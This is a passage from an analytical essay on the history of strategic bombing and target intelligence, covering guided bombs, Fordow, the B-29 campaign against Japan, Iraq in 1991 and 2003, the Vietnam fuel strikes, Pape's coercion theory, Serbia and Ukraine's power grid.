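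The comparison covers a single small target in good conditions. About half of the 10,500 laser-guided bombs that the Air Force dropped over North Vietnam and its neighbors in 1972 and early 1973 were direct hits. In the 1999 war over Kosovo, guided bombs were 35 percent of those used and accounted for 74 percent of the targets destroyed. Guided bombs therefore destroyed about five times as many targets per bomb as unguided bombs, rather than a thousand times as many, partly because aircraft computers had made unguided bombing much more accurate.

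### What limits a campaign once the weapons hit

The toy calculation at the start used a hit rate of 0.2 and had an overall result of 0.028. If guided weapons raise the hit rate to 0.9, the result rises to 0.126. Perfect target selection would then raise it to 0.18. Doubling the share of hits that cause a lasting loss of output, from 0.4 to 0.8, would instead raise it from 0.126 to 0.252. Better target selection adds more than four times as much as it did at the lower hit rate, but with these invented figures the enemy's repairs and stocks matter even more.

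The wars since 1991 partly support this. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that stealth aircraft needed four tons of bombs to bring down an Iraqi bridge in 1991, compared with 12.5 tons in 1972. In 1999 bombers could bring down a Serbian bridge in any weather with four tons of satellite-guided bombs. By then, an attacker that controlled the air needed little more than a bridge's location to destroy it.

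Defenses still reduced bombing accuracy in 1991. Aircraft could place an unguided bomb within 30 feet of a target from low altitude, but Iraqi guns and shoulder-fired missiles around Kuwait kept pilots high, where the same bomb could miss by up to 160 feet. Guided weapons solved that problem, but they made up only 8 percent of the munitions dropped, compared with 68 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Precision bombing was also limited in 1972, when the wing that dropped the laser-guided bombs had just seven aircraft with the best targeting equipment and commanders reserved them for the most important targets.

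Accurate weapons also made mistakes about targets more visible. In February 1991 American aircraft precisely hit the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which planners had listed as a command post. The bombs killed several hundred people who were sheltering inside. The political reaction stopped the strategic bombing of Baghdad for ten days. Hallion defends the choice of target and argues that Iraq was rebuilding its command system, but the attackers evidently did not know who was inside.

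### Fordow

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow lay deep underground, and Western governments had publicly identified it in 2009. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, it won control of the air but had no bomb that could reach the plant, according to *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington research center CSIS. The submarine pens had posed the same problem. The United States had a suitable bomb, the GBU-57, and used it in combat for the first time on June 22.

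President Trump said that the attack had "completely and totally obliterated" an enrichment plant. A leaked American intelligence assessment, made with low confidence within a day of the strikes, concluded that they had probably set the nuclear program back only by months. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities* reports this assessment, the White House's denial of it, and the view of Israel's atomic energy commission that the delay would be "many years". Iran's foreign ministry admitted that some facilities were "badly damaged".

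Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Ynetnews' *IAEA chief* reported that the early assessment rated the damage at Fordow as moderate but enough to put the plant out of action. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said the centrifuges there, which enrich uranium, were "no longer operational", but he thought "annihilated" was too strong a word, according to the Washington Examiner's *Centrifuges at Iran's Fordow 'no longer operational,' Grossi says*. By September 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) put the damage at almost 22,000 centrifuges, all that Iran had installed. A program can lose every working plant and still recover quickly if it keeps its enriched uranium and some spare machines.

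Payload's *Private Eyes in Space Add Context To US Strikes in Iran* (2025) reported that American officials soon acknowledged Iran probably still had its uranium. Commercial satellite pictures had shown trucks at Fordow's tunnel entrances before the strike. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), analysts thought workers were sealing the tunnels with earth but could not rule out that they were removing material.

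In October 2026, after further American and Israeli strikes that year, Grossi told the UN Security Council that there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the bombed sites. The Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) adds that he remained concerned about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade. Sixteen months without repairs is strong evidence that the bombs did lasting damage to the plants, but weaker evidence about the program, because Iran may have chosen not to rebuild sites that its enemies could bomb again.

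Inspectors have not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, and the IAEA says it has no information about the stockpile, Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported in June. In November the agency said it was increasingly worried about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant in 2025 but has never let inspectors in, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported. American or Israeli intelligence may know more, but if not, someone would have to find the plant before the bombs used at Fordow could be used against it.

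## When did planners not know what or where the targets were?

In the Second World War, American planners had much more trouble locating targets in Japan than in Germany. Hansell had found Japanese secrecy impenetrable in 1940, and few Americans had lived or worked in Japan. *Piercing the Fog* (Kreis, Cochran and colleagues, 1996), an Air Force history of wartime intelligence, describes how an Army office in New York that had collected plenty of material on German factories found far less on Japan. Officials also distrusted Japanese Americans too much to make good use of their knowledge of Japan.

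### The coke ovens

In 1943 the Washington committee that had studied Germany turned to Japan. It recommended attacking shipping and the ovens that turn coal into coke, the fuel of blast furnaces. Ovens at two sites in Manchuria made 56 percent of Japan's coke, and the committee thought repairs might take up to two years. The first bases for the B-29, the new American long-range bomber, were around Chengdu in western China, and few important targets in Japan were within range.

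In *B-29s Against Coke Ovens*, A. R. Northridge, an intelligence officer for the American air commander in China, recalls a briefing in which visitors from Washington told his staff that they expected the Japanese steel industry to begin feeling the coke shortage by 1947. His colleagues wanted the bombers to destroy a large Japanese supply base at Hankow instead. Northridge admits that being on the spot biased him, though he also had photographs as evidence.

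The first coke target was the steelworks at Yawata in southern Japan, which B-29s attacked in June 1944. The target chart placed rows of ovens on what was actually an empty sandspit. The real ovens were farther off and undamaged, and there were fewer than half as many as predicted. About twelve miles away, the bombers wrecked Japan's second-largest tank factory, which American intelligence had not known about.

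Analysts had better information about the next coke target, a plant in Manchuria, because they had the plans of the American firm that designed it. But the owners had built only a small fraction of the ovens in the plans.

A correct chart of Yawata would probably not have made that raid succeed, since most crews bombed by radar at night and missed by miles. Choosing coke as the target was the more serious mistake. The committee had assumed that Japanese industry would go on expanding. But by October 1944, *The Army Air Forces in World War II* explains, Japan had lost so many ships that its steelworks were short of iron ore and apparently had coke to spare. The committee now recommended laying mines in shipping lanes, bombing aircraft factories and burning six urban areas.

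### From precision raids to firebombing

In October 1944 the first B-29s arrived in the Mariana Islands, within range of Tokyo. Their commander, Hansell, had almost no photographs of Japan. On November 1 a B-29 fitted with cameras flew over Tokyo and Nagoya in clear weather and brought back about 7,000 pictures. After 16 more flights, some spoiled by cloud, his staff could plot the main targets in time for the first raid on November 24. They aimed it at an engine plant near Tokyo. Analysts had studied the makers' plates on crashed Japanese aircraft and estimated that this plant made 30 to 40 percent of the country's aircraft engines.

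Locating the main plants took about three weeks of photography, but the bombers still could not hit them. At 30,000 feet they met winds of up to 200 knots. Flying downwind, they crossed the target at more than 500 miles an hour, too fast for their bombsights. Fewer than 10 percent of the bombs landed in the target areas. Curtis LeMay, who replaced Hansell in January 1945, told Arnold that the weather had given him "one operational shot at a target" in his first six weeks. American codebreakers in Hawaii had been reading Japanese weather reports for years, but in late 1944 they still had no liaison with the bomber force.

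On the night of March 9, LeMay sent his bombers to Tokyo at low altitude with incendiaries. They burned about 15 square miles of the city and, by the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's estimate, killed or injured about 185,000 people. Raids on 66 cities followed. The survey estimated that air attacks, including the two atomic bombs, killed about 330,000 Japanese civilians.

Kreis and colleagues give several reasons for the change besides the weather. Japan had few night fighters that could find a bomber by radar, and its anti-aircraft fire was weaker than Germany's. Arnold was under pressure to justify the huge cost of the B-29, and his representative told LeMay he would be fired if he did not get results. The Army had burned model Japanese villages in Utah and Florida to find the best bomb. Analysts believed much war production took place in small workshops scattered among houses.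 They also thought they knew too little about particular factories, and as late as October 1944 the committee called this a major obstacle to choosing targets.

That autumn, the new Joint Target Group brought the services' target analysts together. According to Schmidt, it concluded that Japan's economy had no strategic bottlenecks. Hansell later said the group had simply adopted a tactic that was easier to carry out and measure. Arnold had replaced him because the B-29 raids were bringing too few results, so he had his own record to defend, but later bombing results partly support him. When LeMay's crews also began bombing by day from 20,000 feet or lower, 35 to 40 percent of their bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Flying lower improved precision bombing more than further target research could have.

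The workshops did exist, however, and plants with fewer than 250 workers accounted for half of Tokyo's industrial output. No bomber of 1945 could have attacked them one at a time, even with a complete list of addresses. The analysts also knew less about fire than they thought. In 1943 air intelligence had estimated that 1,690 tons of well-placed incendiaries would destroy 20 of Japan's most important cities, but the bombers dropped 1,667 tons on Tokyo alone in that one night.

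### Ships, mines and railways

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey examined what was holding back each Japanese industry in July 1945, the last full month of the war.

| Industry | Capacity lost to bombing and dispersal | Output in July 1945, as a share of its peak | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engines | 75% | 25% | Damaged plants, unfinished new sites |
| Airframes | 60% | 40% | Dispersal, then damage |
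| Oil refining | 83% | Under 15% | No crude oil |
| Aluminum | 35% (all light metals) | 9% | No imported ore |
| Shipbuilding | 15% | 25% | Too little steel |

Bombing determined how many aircraft Japan could build, but factories in most other industries had already run out of raw materials because submarines and aircraft had sunk the ships that carried them. Bombers dropped 10,600 tons of bombs on refineries that had almost no oil to refine. According to the survey, Japan's economy was largely being "destroyed twice over", by the loss of shipping and by bombing.

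The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the loss of imports alone would have cut war production to 40 to 50 percent below its 1944 peak by August 1945, even without any bombing of Japan's cities and factories. Total industrial output in July was about 60 percent below its peak. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that the blockade did most of the economic damage. The raids added to it. In 39 cities, plants that had been bombed were producing 27 percent of their peak output, compared with 54 percent at plants that had not been hit.

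In late March 1945, B-29s began mining Japan's harbors and straits, eventually laying about 12,000 mines. When reconnaissance crews saw that the Japanese had cleared a channel, the bombers mined it again. From March to the end of the war, mines sank or badly damaged 670 ships and caused 63 percent of Japan's merchant shipping losses. In the RAND study *Lessons From an Aerial Mining Campaign*, Sallagar (1974) notes that senior commanders had not expected such success.

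The survey thought that mining should have started in December 1944, along with an early attack on the railways, which had taken over much of the coal traffic as ships disappeared. Japan had few main lines, and they crossed many bridges. The survey calculated that 650 bomber sorties dropping 5,200 tons on about twenty crossings and exposed stretches of line would have cut the country into five isolated zones. Keeping the lines closed would have taken one and a half times that tonnage each month. From April to mid-August this comes to about 33,000 tons, less than a third of the 104,000 tons the B-29s dropped on cities.

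Nobody tested this plan, because the railway attack was only beginning when Japan surrendered. The estimate depends on bomber crews seeing their targets, which they rarely could in winter during LeMay's first six weeks. It also depends on Japanese repair crews staying as slow as they had been elsewhere. But even if the railway attack had needed twice the estimated tonnage, it would have needed less than burning the cities.

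The survey is only partly convincing when it blames some of the wasted effort on a lack of economic intelligence before the war, since the Washington committee had listed merchant shipping first among its target systems in February 1944. The analysts knew that Japan depended on ships, but they knew much less about how close its shipping losses had brought it to collapse. Northridge recalls that nobody photographed the Manchurian and Korean ports until less than a month before the end of the war. He believed earlier pictures would have shown that the ports were almost empty and that Japan could not fight on for long.

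### Iraq's nuclear program

When the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait began in January 1991, the American-led coalition could hit almost any building it chose, but its target list contained only two nuclear sites. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the U.S. Air Force's official study of the campaign, UN inspectors later uncovered more than twenty sites involved in the Iraqi nuclear weapons program, sixteen of which they described as main facilities. Planners added nuclear targets during the war, but destroying every nuclear site on the first list would have left about nine-tenths of the program's sites intact.

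Damage reports covered only the sites that planners had listed, so they could not show how many sites were missing from the list. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reports that wartime assessments judged that 16 of the 21 sites (76 percent) that planners had classed as nuclear, biological or chemical had been destroyed.

Most of the sites planners missed were fixed buildings, some of them very large, whose purpose Iraq had hidden. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq worked in secret on enriching uranium, mainly by a method the United States had dropped soon after the Second World War, and Western analysts were not looking for it. Inspectors uncovered the program through defectors, seized documents and visits to the buildings, and then supervised the destruction of much of the equipment.

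### The hunt for mobile launchers

Iraq also fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, many of them from trucks. By the end of the war, coalition aircraft had flown 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, including factories and fixed launch sites as well as trucks, according to Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. The magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports that UN inspectors found no hard evidence that air attack had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Many of the vehicles that pilots mistook for launchers were fuel trucks or something similar.

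Within ten minutes of firing, a launcher could be five miles away, anywhere in a circle of about 78 square miles. After twenty minutes at the same speed, the circle covers about 314 square miles, because the area grows with the square of the time. The Gulf War Air Power Survey counted 42 occasions on which aircraft already on patrol saw a missile launch, and even then the crew could find the launcher well enough to drop a bomb on only eight of them.

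The patrols may still have helped. Iraq fired fewer missiles after the first days of the war, perhaps because launcher crews spent more time hiding. Commandos also reported finding launchers that aircraft had missed, including nine under one highway bridge.

The coalition knew that the launchers existed, what they looked like and roughly where they operated, but information about their exact locations went out of date too quickly to be useful. More analysis before the war could not have solved this problem.

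### Leaders and street addresses

The United States tried to kill Iraq's leaders when it invaded the country in 2003. On the first night, it struck a farm outside Baghdad with stealth aircraft and about 40 cruise missiles after an informant wrongly reported that Saddam Hussein was there. On April 7, a bomber hit a block in the city less than an hour after a similar report. The strike missed him and killed 18 civilians, Human Rights Watch estimated.

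American officials acknowledged fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders, and Human Rights Watch found that none killed its intended target. The attackers often relied on satellite phone locations that were accurate only to within about 100 meters. A circle of that radius covers nearly eight acres, enough for dozens of houses, while the bombs usually landed within about 10 meters of the point the crew chose. The leader could also have left or lent his phone to someone else.

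Planners can also get a building's location wrong. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five satellite-guided bombs, killing three people. The CIA had meant to attack a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred yards away. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that staff had used an unsuitable method to work out the arms agency's position from its street address, and that the databases of protected buildings still listed the embassy at its old site. The Chinese government rejected this explanation. Press reports also partly blame outdated information for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

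In the summer of 1950, a small group at the American headquarters in Tokyo picked 220 targets in Korea in just over two weeks. Schmidt reports that about 20 percent of them did not exist and attributes the errors to faulty maps and to maps the staff misread.

### Which targets stayed hidden

Analysts in the same war found ordinary industry quickly. An urgent study at Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, identified North Korea's five main industrial centers within weeks of the invasion. Japan was the hardest case of its time, but three weeks of photography were enough to locate its main aircraft plants. Fixed industrial plants seldom stayed unknown for long once the attacker could fly cameras over them. Launchers and leaders remained hard to locate because their positions changed faster than anyone could report them.

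Iraq's nuclear plants were fixed targets, but planners did not know about most of them. Photographs showed the buildings but not their purpose. Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen, may be a similar case. A factory whose product is secret can therefore be as hard to target as a truck, although it stays in place once identified.

Planners also lost track of targets when production was dispersed. Japan's aircraft makers began moving into tunnels and scattered buildings after the first raids, as Germany's had done. Iraq hid most of its missile production equipment, components and documents before the bombing started, so the coalition struck the right factories after most of this had been moved.

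Hiding industry during a war disrupted production. Japan had put off dispersal because its forces needed aircraft at once, and when the raids forced it to move, the tunnels, rail spurs and power lines were not ready. The bombers therefore cut engine production without having to find the new sites. Iraq had moved its missile equipment and concealed its nuclear work before the war began, so the coalition did not benefit from similar disruption.

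## Why did destroying the right target sometimes bring little military result?

In 1991 the coalition knew where Iraq's power stations were, and its aircraft put most of their capacity out of action, but the Iraqi army had its own generators and barely depended on the stations. The United States had a similar result in North Vietnam in 1966, when its aircraft destroyed most of the country's fuel storage in a month without causing a serious shortage.

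### The list of 94 targets

In 1964 communist forces, with help from the North, seemed to be winning the war in South Vietnam. A working group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, examined 451 possible targets in North Vietnam. In August the chiefs sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara a list of 94.

Several historians have described this list as an attempt to bomb North Vietnam the way the Allies had bombed Germany. In his dissertation, *Air Power and Limited War*, Clodfelter (1987) partly blames the failure of the American air campaigns against the North on air commanders' belief that destroying vital industries would destroy an enemy's ability and will to fight. Kamps (2001) published the list in *The JCS 94-Target List* to refute the comparison with the bombing of Germany. He counted 113 items because some of the 94 targets served several purposes.

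| Kind of target | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transport, including ports | 32 | 28% |
| Ammunition, fuel and other supplies | 30 | 27% |
| Troops | 23 | 20% |
| Command and communications | 11 | 10% |
| Airfields | 9 | 8% |
| Industry | 8 | 7% |

Kamps is right that the planners understood that North Vietnam was not like Germany. They knew that its weapons came from the Soviet Union and China, and they wanted to cut the supply. Their 13-week plan would have hit roads and bases in the south of the country first, then the railways from China and the ports, and industry last.

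President Lyndon Johnson never approved the plan and instead increased the bombing in steps. He wanted to keep China and the Soviet Union out of the war, which Clodfelter calls a negative objective because a government can achieve it only by limiting its use of force. According to a CIA report from early 1966, quoted in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations staff study *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), almost 80 percent of North Vietnam's small modern industry was still safe from air attack.

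Most large power plants stayed off limits until early 1967, which gave North Vietnam time to acquire and scatter many small generators and strengthen its air defenses. It had 1,400 anti-aircraft guns in September 1964 and 7,500 by October 1968, along with about 200 missile sites.

### The fuel strikes of 1966

In late 1965 the Joint Chiefs argued that attacking North Vietnam's fuel would hurt its supply effort more than attacking any other single target system. Fuel looked like a textbook critical target because North Vietnam had no oil wells or refineries, nearly all its fuel arrived by sea at Haiphong, and 13 sites held 97 percent of its storage capacity.

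The CIA's *Effect of Destruction of North Vietnamese Petroleum Storage Facilities on the War* (1966), a forecast written with the Defense Intelligence Agency three weeks before the strikes, was much less hopeful. It estimated that losing all the main storage sites would leave North Vietnam enough fuel for 60 days of normal use, or 90 days of essential use. In that time, the country could probably restore the flow of fuel with Soviet and Chinese help, and so keep sending men and supplies to the South.

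The agencies' figures also show how little of the fuel went to the war in the South. North Vietnam was using about 206,000 tons a year. About 3 percent of this went into Laos, where the main supply route ran, and the trucks carrying supplies for South Vietnam burned only a quarter of that. If those trucks got fuel first, bombing would have had to cut the country's supply by more than 99 percent to stop them. Fuel for the four southern provinces that supported the route, including civilian use, was only about 15 percent of the total.

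American aircraft attacked North Vietnam's fuel storage on June 29, 1966, and by the end of July they had destroyed 70 percent of the capacity at large sites. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, explains why this had so little effect. North Vietnam had begun dispersing its storage in the summer of 1965. Tankers anchored offshore and unloaded into barges, usually at night, and boats took the fuel to hundreds of hidden sites. More fuel arrived in drums.

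At the end of 1966 North Vietnam could still store 84,000 to 94,000 metric tons of fuel, more than five months' supply at the CIA's estimated rate of use. The Defense Intelligence Agency had been reporting the share of storage destroyed without comparing it with what the country needed or could import. By September 1966 both agencies agreed they had no evidence of a shortage. In January 1967 McNamara told senators that fuel imports were about as high as they would have been if the Americans had never bombed the Haiphong docks.

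### What the JASON scientists found

During the fuel strikes, a group of academic scientists was studying the whole bombing campaign. Four scholars from Harvard and MIT had offered McNamara a summer study of the war's technical problems. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research center, ran it through JASON, its division for outside scientists. The group grew to 67 people, including 20 of the institute's staff. After ten days of official briefings in June, it split into four teams, which reported at the end of August.

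The scientists had the same intelligence as the government, but they compared the damage with what North Vietnam needed to keep fighting. By mid-July 1966 the bombing had done about $86 million of damage. The Soviet Union and China had given North Vietnam $250 million to $400 million in aid in 1965 alone. The North made few of the weapons its troops used, and mostly served as a "logistic funnel" for foreign supplies. These supplies took up only a fraction of the transport network's capacity. Many farm workers were underemployed, so the North could put them on repairs without losing much production.

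The study concluded that the bombing had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support operations in the South at their current level. The scientists thought that political limits explained only part of this, and that even mining the ports and bombing more heavily would probably not stop the flow of supplies.

They also criticized how officials judged the campaign. Analysts counted the damage in the North and followed the fighting in the South, but rarely studied how one affected the other. The scientists therefore saw no firm basis for saying whether any feasible amount of bombing would work. They instead proposed a barrier of mines and sensors across the supply routes, costing about $800 million a year. They expected North Vietnam to find ways around that too.

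Comparing dollars of damage with dollars of aid is crude, because a new truck does not replace a bridge or a trained driver. The bombing did place a heavy burden on North Vietnam. By 1968 the country had 475,000 to 600,000 civilians repairing damage and another 110,000 military personnel on air defense, and one official estimate put civilian deaths at about 52,000.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *An Evaluation of the Effects of the Air Campaign Against North Vietnam* held that the air campaign was "directly and decisively related" to success or failure in the South, because the enemy was fighting a single war. It is fair to criticize studies that treat the air campaign and the war in the South separately, but the scientists had made the same criticism. A second JASON study, in December 1967, found that aid to North Vietnam was worth more than four times the damage and that the country was a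 stronger military power than before the bombing.

### How little the forces in the South needed

An intelligence estimate of February 1966, *Possible Effects of a Proposed US Course of Action on DRV Capability*, put the supplies that North Vietnam sent south in 1965 at well under 10,000 tons, or at most 27 tons a day. The communist forces in the South got almost all their food and fuel locally.

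They needed more as the war grew, but the amounts stayed small. In a 1969 review by President Richard Nixon's administration, the CIA and the defense secretary's office put the need at 10 to 15 truckloads a day. They and the State Department estimated that traffic used less than 15 percent of the available road capacity. American commanders in Saigon replied that they had blocked two key roads 80 percent of the time in late 1968. But a road that is open a fifth of the time can still carry traffic that needs only 15 percent of its capacity.

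The commanders and the CIA agreed that air attacks destroyed 20 to 35 percent of the supplies moving through Laos. At the higher rate, North Vietnam had to send about 23 truckloads for 15 to arrive. The commanders believed North Vietnam could not replace the losses, while the CIA thought it easily could. The continued growth of communist forces in the South supports the CIA's view.

### What was different in 1972

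On March 30, 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. Such an army uses fuel and shells every day and cannot rely on villages for supplies. Nixon resumed full bombing of the North and mined its ports, and by October the offensive had failed.

Clodfelter thinks the bombing of 1972 achieved more for several reasons. The enemy was fighting a conventional war, which suited American bombing doctrine, and attacked just before the season of good flying weather. American crews had the guided bombs that brought down the Thanh Hoa bridge. Nixon's diplomacy with Beijing and Moscow had made them less likely to intervene, so he could lift many of Johnson's restrictions. Nixon also had a more limited aim, to withdraw American troops without an immediate communist victory, while Johnson had wanted a stable, independent South Vietnam.

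These changes happened at the same time, so nobody can say how much the attacks on supplies contributed. American aircraft also bombed the invading troops directly, and South Vietnamese soldiers fought them on the ground. Clodfelter (2015) reports that over the whole war the United States dropped a million tons of bombs on North Vietnam and four million on the South.

In December 1972 heavy bombers attacked Hanoi and Haiphong for eleven days, and North Vietnam signed a peace agreement the next month. Landsmann's staff-course essay *Operation Linebacker II* notes that repair crews soon restored Hanoi's electricity and that generators kept essential services going in the meantime. The agreement let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, which they conquered in 1975.

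In 1965, communist forces needed so little from outside that they could have kept fighting as guerrillas through a long interruption in supplies. Some air commanders nevertheless argued that the same attack that year would have won the war. Kamps quotes the historian Douglas Pike in support of this view and adds that the war was already turning conventional in 1964. Kamps has a better case about the longer run, because years of imported weapons helped North Vietnam build the army that won in 1975, and an early blockade might have slowed that buildup. His version of the plan also required ground troops to cut the route through Laos.

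### Iraq's electricity

Colonel John Warden called his 1990 plan for bombing Iraq Instant Thunder, to contrast it with Rolling Thunder, the gradual campaign of 1965 to 1968. According to West, Warden insisted that destroying Iraq's centers of gravity would leave its leaders unable to resist American policy. Commanders made the plan one part of a larger campaign that also attacked the Iraqi army.

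Baghdad lost its electricity almost at once in the 1991 Gulf War. The Gulf War Air Power Survey found that attacks eventually made about 88 percent of Iraq's generating capacity unavailable, by damaging plants or cutting them off from the grid. Yet Saddam Hussein's government stayed in control and kept firing missiles. Military headquarters and air defense units had their own generators, though these were probably less reliable than the grid. Troops in Kuwait lived in trenches and bunkers on supplies the army had already brought forward. Losing power also stopped factories, but Iraq was fighting with weapons it already had, and the war lasted only six weeks.

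Civilians had far fewer generators. Without electricity, pumps could not supply clean water, and untreated sewage flowed into the rivers that people drank from. A UN mission that visited in March 1991 described the results of the bombing as "near-apocalyptic". Alberto Ascherio and colleagues surveyed Iraqi households later that year and estimated in The New England Journal of Medicine in 1992 that over 46,900 more children than normal had died between January and August. They attributed the deaths to the war and the trade sanctions together. The survey could not isolate the deaths caused by the loss of electricity, and the uprisings after the war also disrupted services.

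American planners wanted damage that Iraq could repair fairly quickly after the war, but some units aimed at parts of the power stations that took much longer to replace. The harm to civilians lasted for months, although the military benefit was over in weeks.

### Pape's argument and his critics

In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) compared more than thirty air campaigns to find out when bombing makes a government give in. He concluded that bombing works when it attacks the enemy's military strategy. He calls this approach denial, because it convinces the enemy that it cannot win what it is fighting for. Attacks on the economy, the population or the leaders rarely succeed, he found.

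His reasoning starts from a simple formula:

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

R is the value to a government of continuing to resist. B is what it hopes to gain or keep by resisting, and p(B) is its chance of doing so. C is the cost of resisting, and p(C) is the chance of bearing that cost. The government gives in when R falls below zero. The example below assumes that the government is certain to bear the cost, so p(C) is 1.

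| Toy case (invented figures) | B | p(B) | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bombing | 100 | 0.6 | 25 | 35 |
| Bombing doubles the cost | 100 | 0.6 | 50 | 10 |
| Bombing doubles the cost, but allies pay three-quarters of the increase | 100 | 0.6 | 31 | 29 |
| Attacks on the army cut the chance of success | 100 | 0.2 | 25 | −5 |

Bombing industry increases a country's losses, but governments fighting for their territory or survival usually accept very heavy losses. The bombing lowers the country's chance of success only if its army needs new production before the war ends and cannot get it elsewhere. Pape thinks this happens mainly in long wars of attrition. He credits the attacks on Iraq's army, rather than on Baghdad, with making Saddam ready to leave Kuwait shortly before the ground offensive.

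Warden and Barry Watts answered Pape in Security Studies in the winter of 1997–98. Warden argued that old cases are a poor guide because precise weapons now allow an attacker to hit all of a country's vital systems at nearly the same time, which no earlier campaign could do. The 1991 campaign against Iraq came close to testing this, but it did not paralyze Iraq's leaders. Watts doubted that anyone could draw reliable general laws from past wars, because each depended on its own accidents and on information that historians lack. His objection is stronger because it applies to every theory of bombing, including Warden's.

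Pape also counts bombing as a success only if it makes a government give in. By that standard it failed against Germany, which fought until its armies collapsed, although the loss of fuel badly weakened its forces. His book is good evidence about when governments give in, but it does not settle how far bombing can help defeat one that refuses.

### Serbia in 1999

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, the federation of Serbia and Montenegro, on March 24, 1999, to stop Serbian forces from attacking the Albanian majority in Kosovo. Many NATO leaders expected Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, to yield within days, but he held out for 78 days. The bombing could not prevent Serbian forces from driving more than 800,000 Albanians out of Kosovo during that time. Serbian troops scattered, hid and set out decoys, and at the end they withdrew in good order with most of their heavy equipment.

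NATO gradually widened the attack to bridges, refineries and factories. On May 2 it cut off electricity to about 70 percent of Serbia. Engineers soon restored most of the supply, but attacks later that month did more lasting damage. On June 3 Milošević accepted NATO's main terms.

In a 2001 RAND study, Stephen Hosmer concluded that Milošević gave in mainly because he expected much heavier bombing of his country's infrastructure and feared that the hardship would cost him power. If so, Serbia is an exception to Pape's rule. Other writers emphasize that Russia had stopped supporting Milošević's position, that NATO was openly discussing an invasion, and that Albanian guerrillas were on the offensive. NATO had also softened its terms by dropping its demand for free movement of its troops throughout Yugoslavia and by putting Kosovo under the United Nations.

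In Pape's formula, heavier bombing would have increased the harm from resisting, while the loss of Russian support and the prospect of invasion would have lowered the chance of success. The softer terms gave Milošević less to gain by holding out. All these changes came within a few weeks, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered most. The damage to industry probably contributed by putting political pressure on Milošević, since his forces in Kosovo never ran short enough of anything to stop fighting.

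### Wrong target or wrong strategy?

The bombing of Iraq's electricity supply was partly a failure of target analysis. Warden's staff identified a system that the country depended on but the army in Kuwait needed very little. A study of the army's needs would have ranked electricity lower as a way to force the army out of Kuwait. The mistake did not lose the coalition the war, because other aircraft were attacking that army at the same time.

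The fuel strikes on North Vietnam were mainly a failure of strategy. Before the first raid, government analysts correctly predicted that the supply effort would survive. Better analysis would have helped only if it had changed the minds of leaders who already had a good forecast. The obvious alternative was to close the ports and the railways from China. Johnson knew about these targets but ruled them out because he feared a wider war. Even if he had attacked them, the forces in the South needed so few supplies that destroying any target system would probably not have stopped the fighting quickly.

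In Serbia, NATO chose a strategy that could not achieve its original aim. Soldiers and police with rifles and trucks were forcing people from their homes, and bombing factories or power stations would not have stopped them in time, whichever ones NATO chose.

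## What do the attacks on Ukraine's power system and Russia's refineries show?

Serbian engineers restored most of their country's electricity soon after NATO first cut it off in 1999. Ukrainian engineers have been doing similar work since October 2022, when Russia began attacking their power system with missiles and drones. Ukraine has attacked Russian oil refineries with long-range drones since 2024.

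Both sides could identify most of the important targets from the start. Power stations and refineries are huge, take years to build and cannot move, and commercial satellites photograph them regularly. Yet neither campaign succeeded early, which suggests that finding targets was not the main obstacle. Ukraine's grid has survived four winters of attack, and Russia's refineries kept most drivers supplied until 2026.

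### What Russia already knew

Ukraine's grid dates from Soviet times and ran as a single system with Russia's until February 2022, so Russian engineers knew it well. Russian hackers had also broken into it. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) recounts that they cut power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015 and attacked part of Kyiv's supply a year later. The U.S. Justice Department has since charged six officers of Russian military intelligence with these attacks.

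### Capacity lost and restored

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy supply, tracks the generating capacity that Ukraine can turn up or down on demand (this excludes wind and solar power). The first four figures in the table come from the IEA's *Ukraine's energy security*, which also quotes the Ukrainian energy ministry's forecast for October 2025. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

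| Date | Available capacity | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | 38 GW | – |
| After the first year of war | About 19 GW | Occupation and bombing |
| Mid-2024 | 12 GW | Concentrated attacks from March |
| Before winter 2024/25 | About 15 GW | Repairs |
| October 2025 | 17.6 GW (forecast) | Repairs and new plants |
| Winter 2025/26 | 10.5–12 GW | More than 9 GW damaged |
| August 2026 | 12 GW | Repairs, then new attacks |

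The winter figure comes from *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026), a study for the research group Green Deal Ukraina. The last figure is the energy minister's, as reported in *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity* (Aris, 2026). The rows do not count exactly the same plants, and Aris gives only 14 GW for September 2025.

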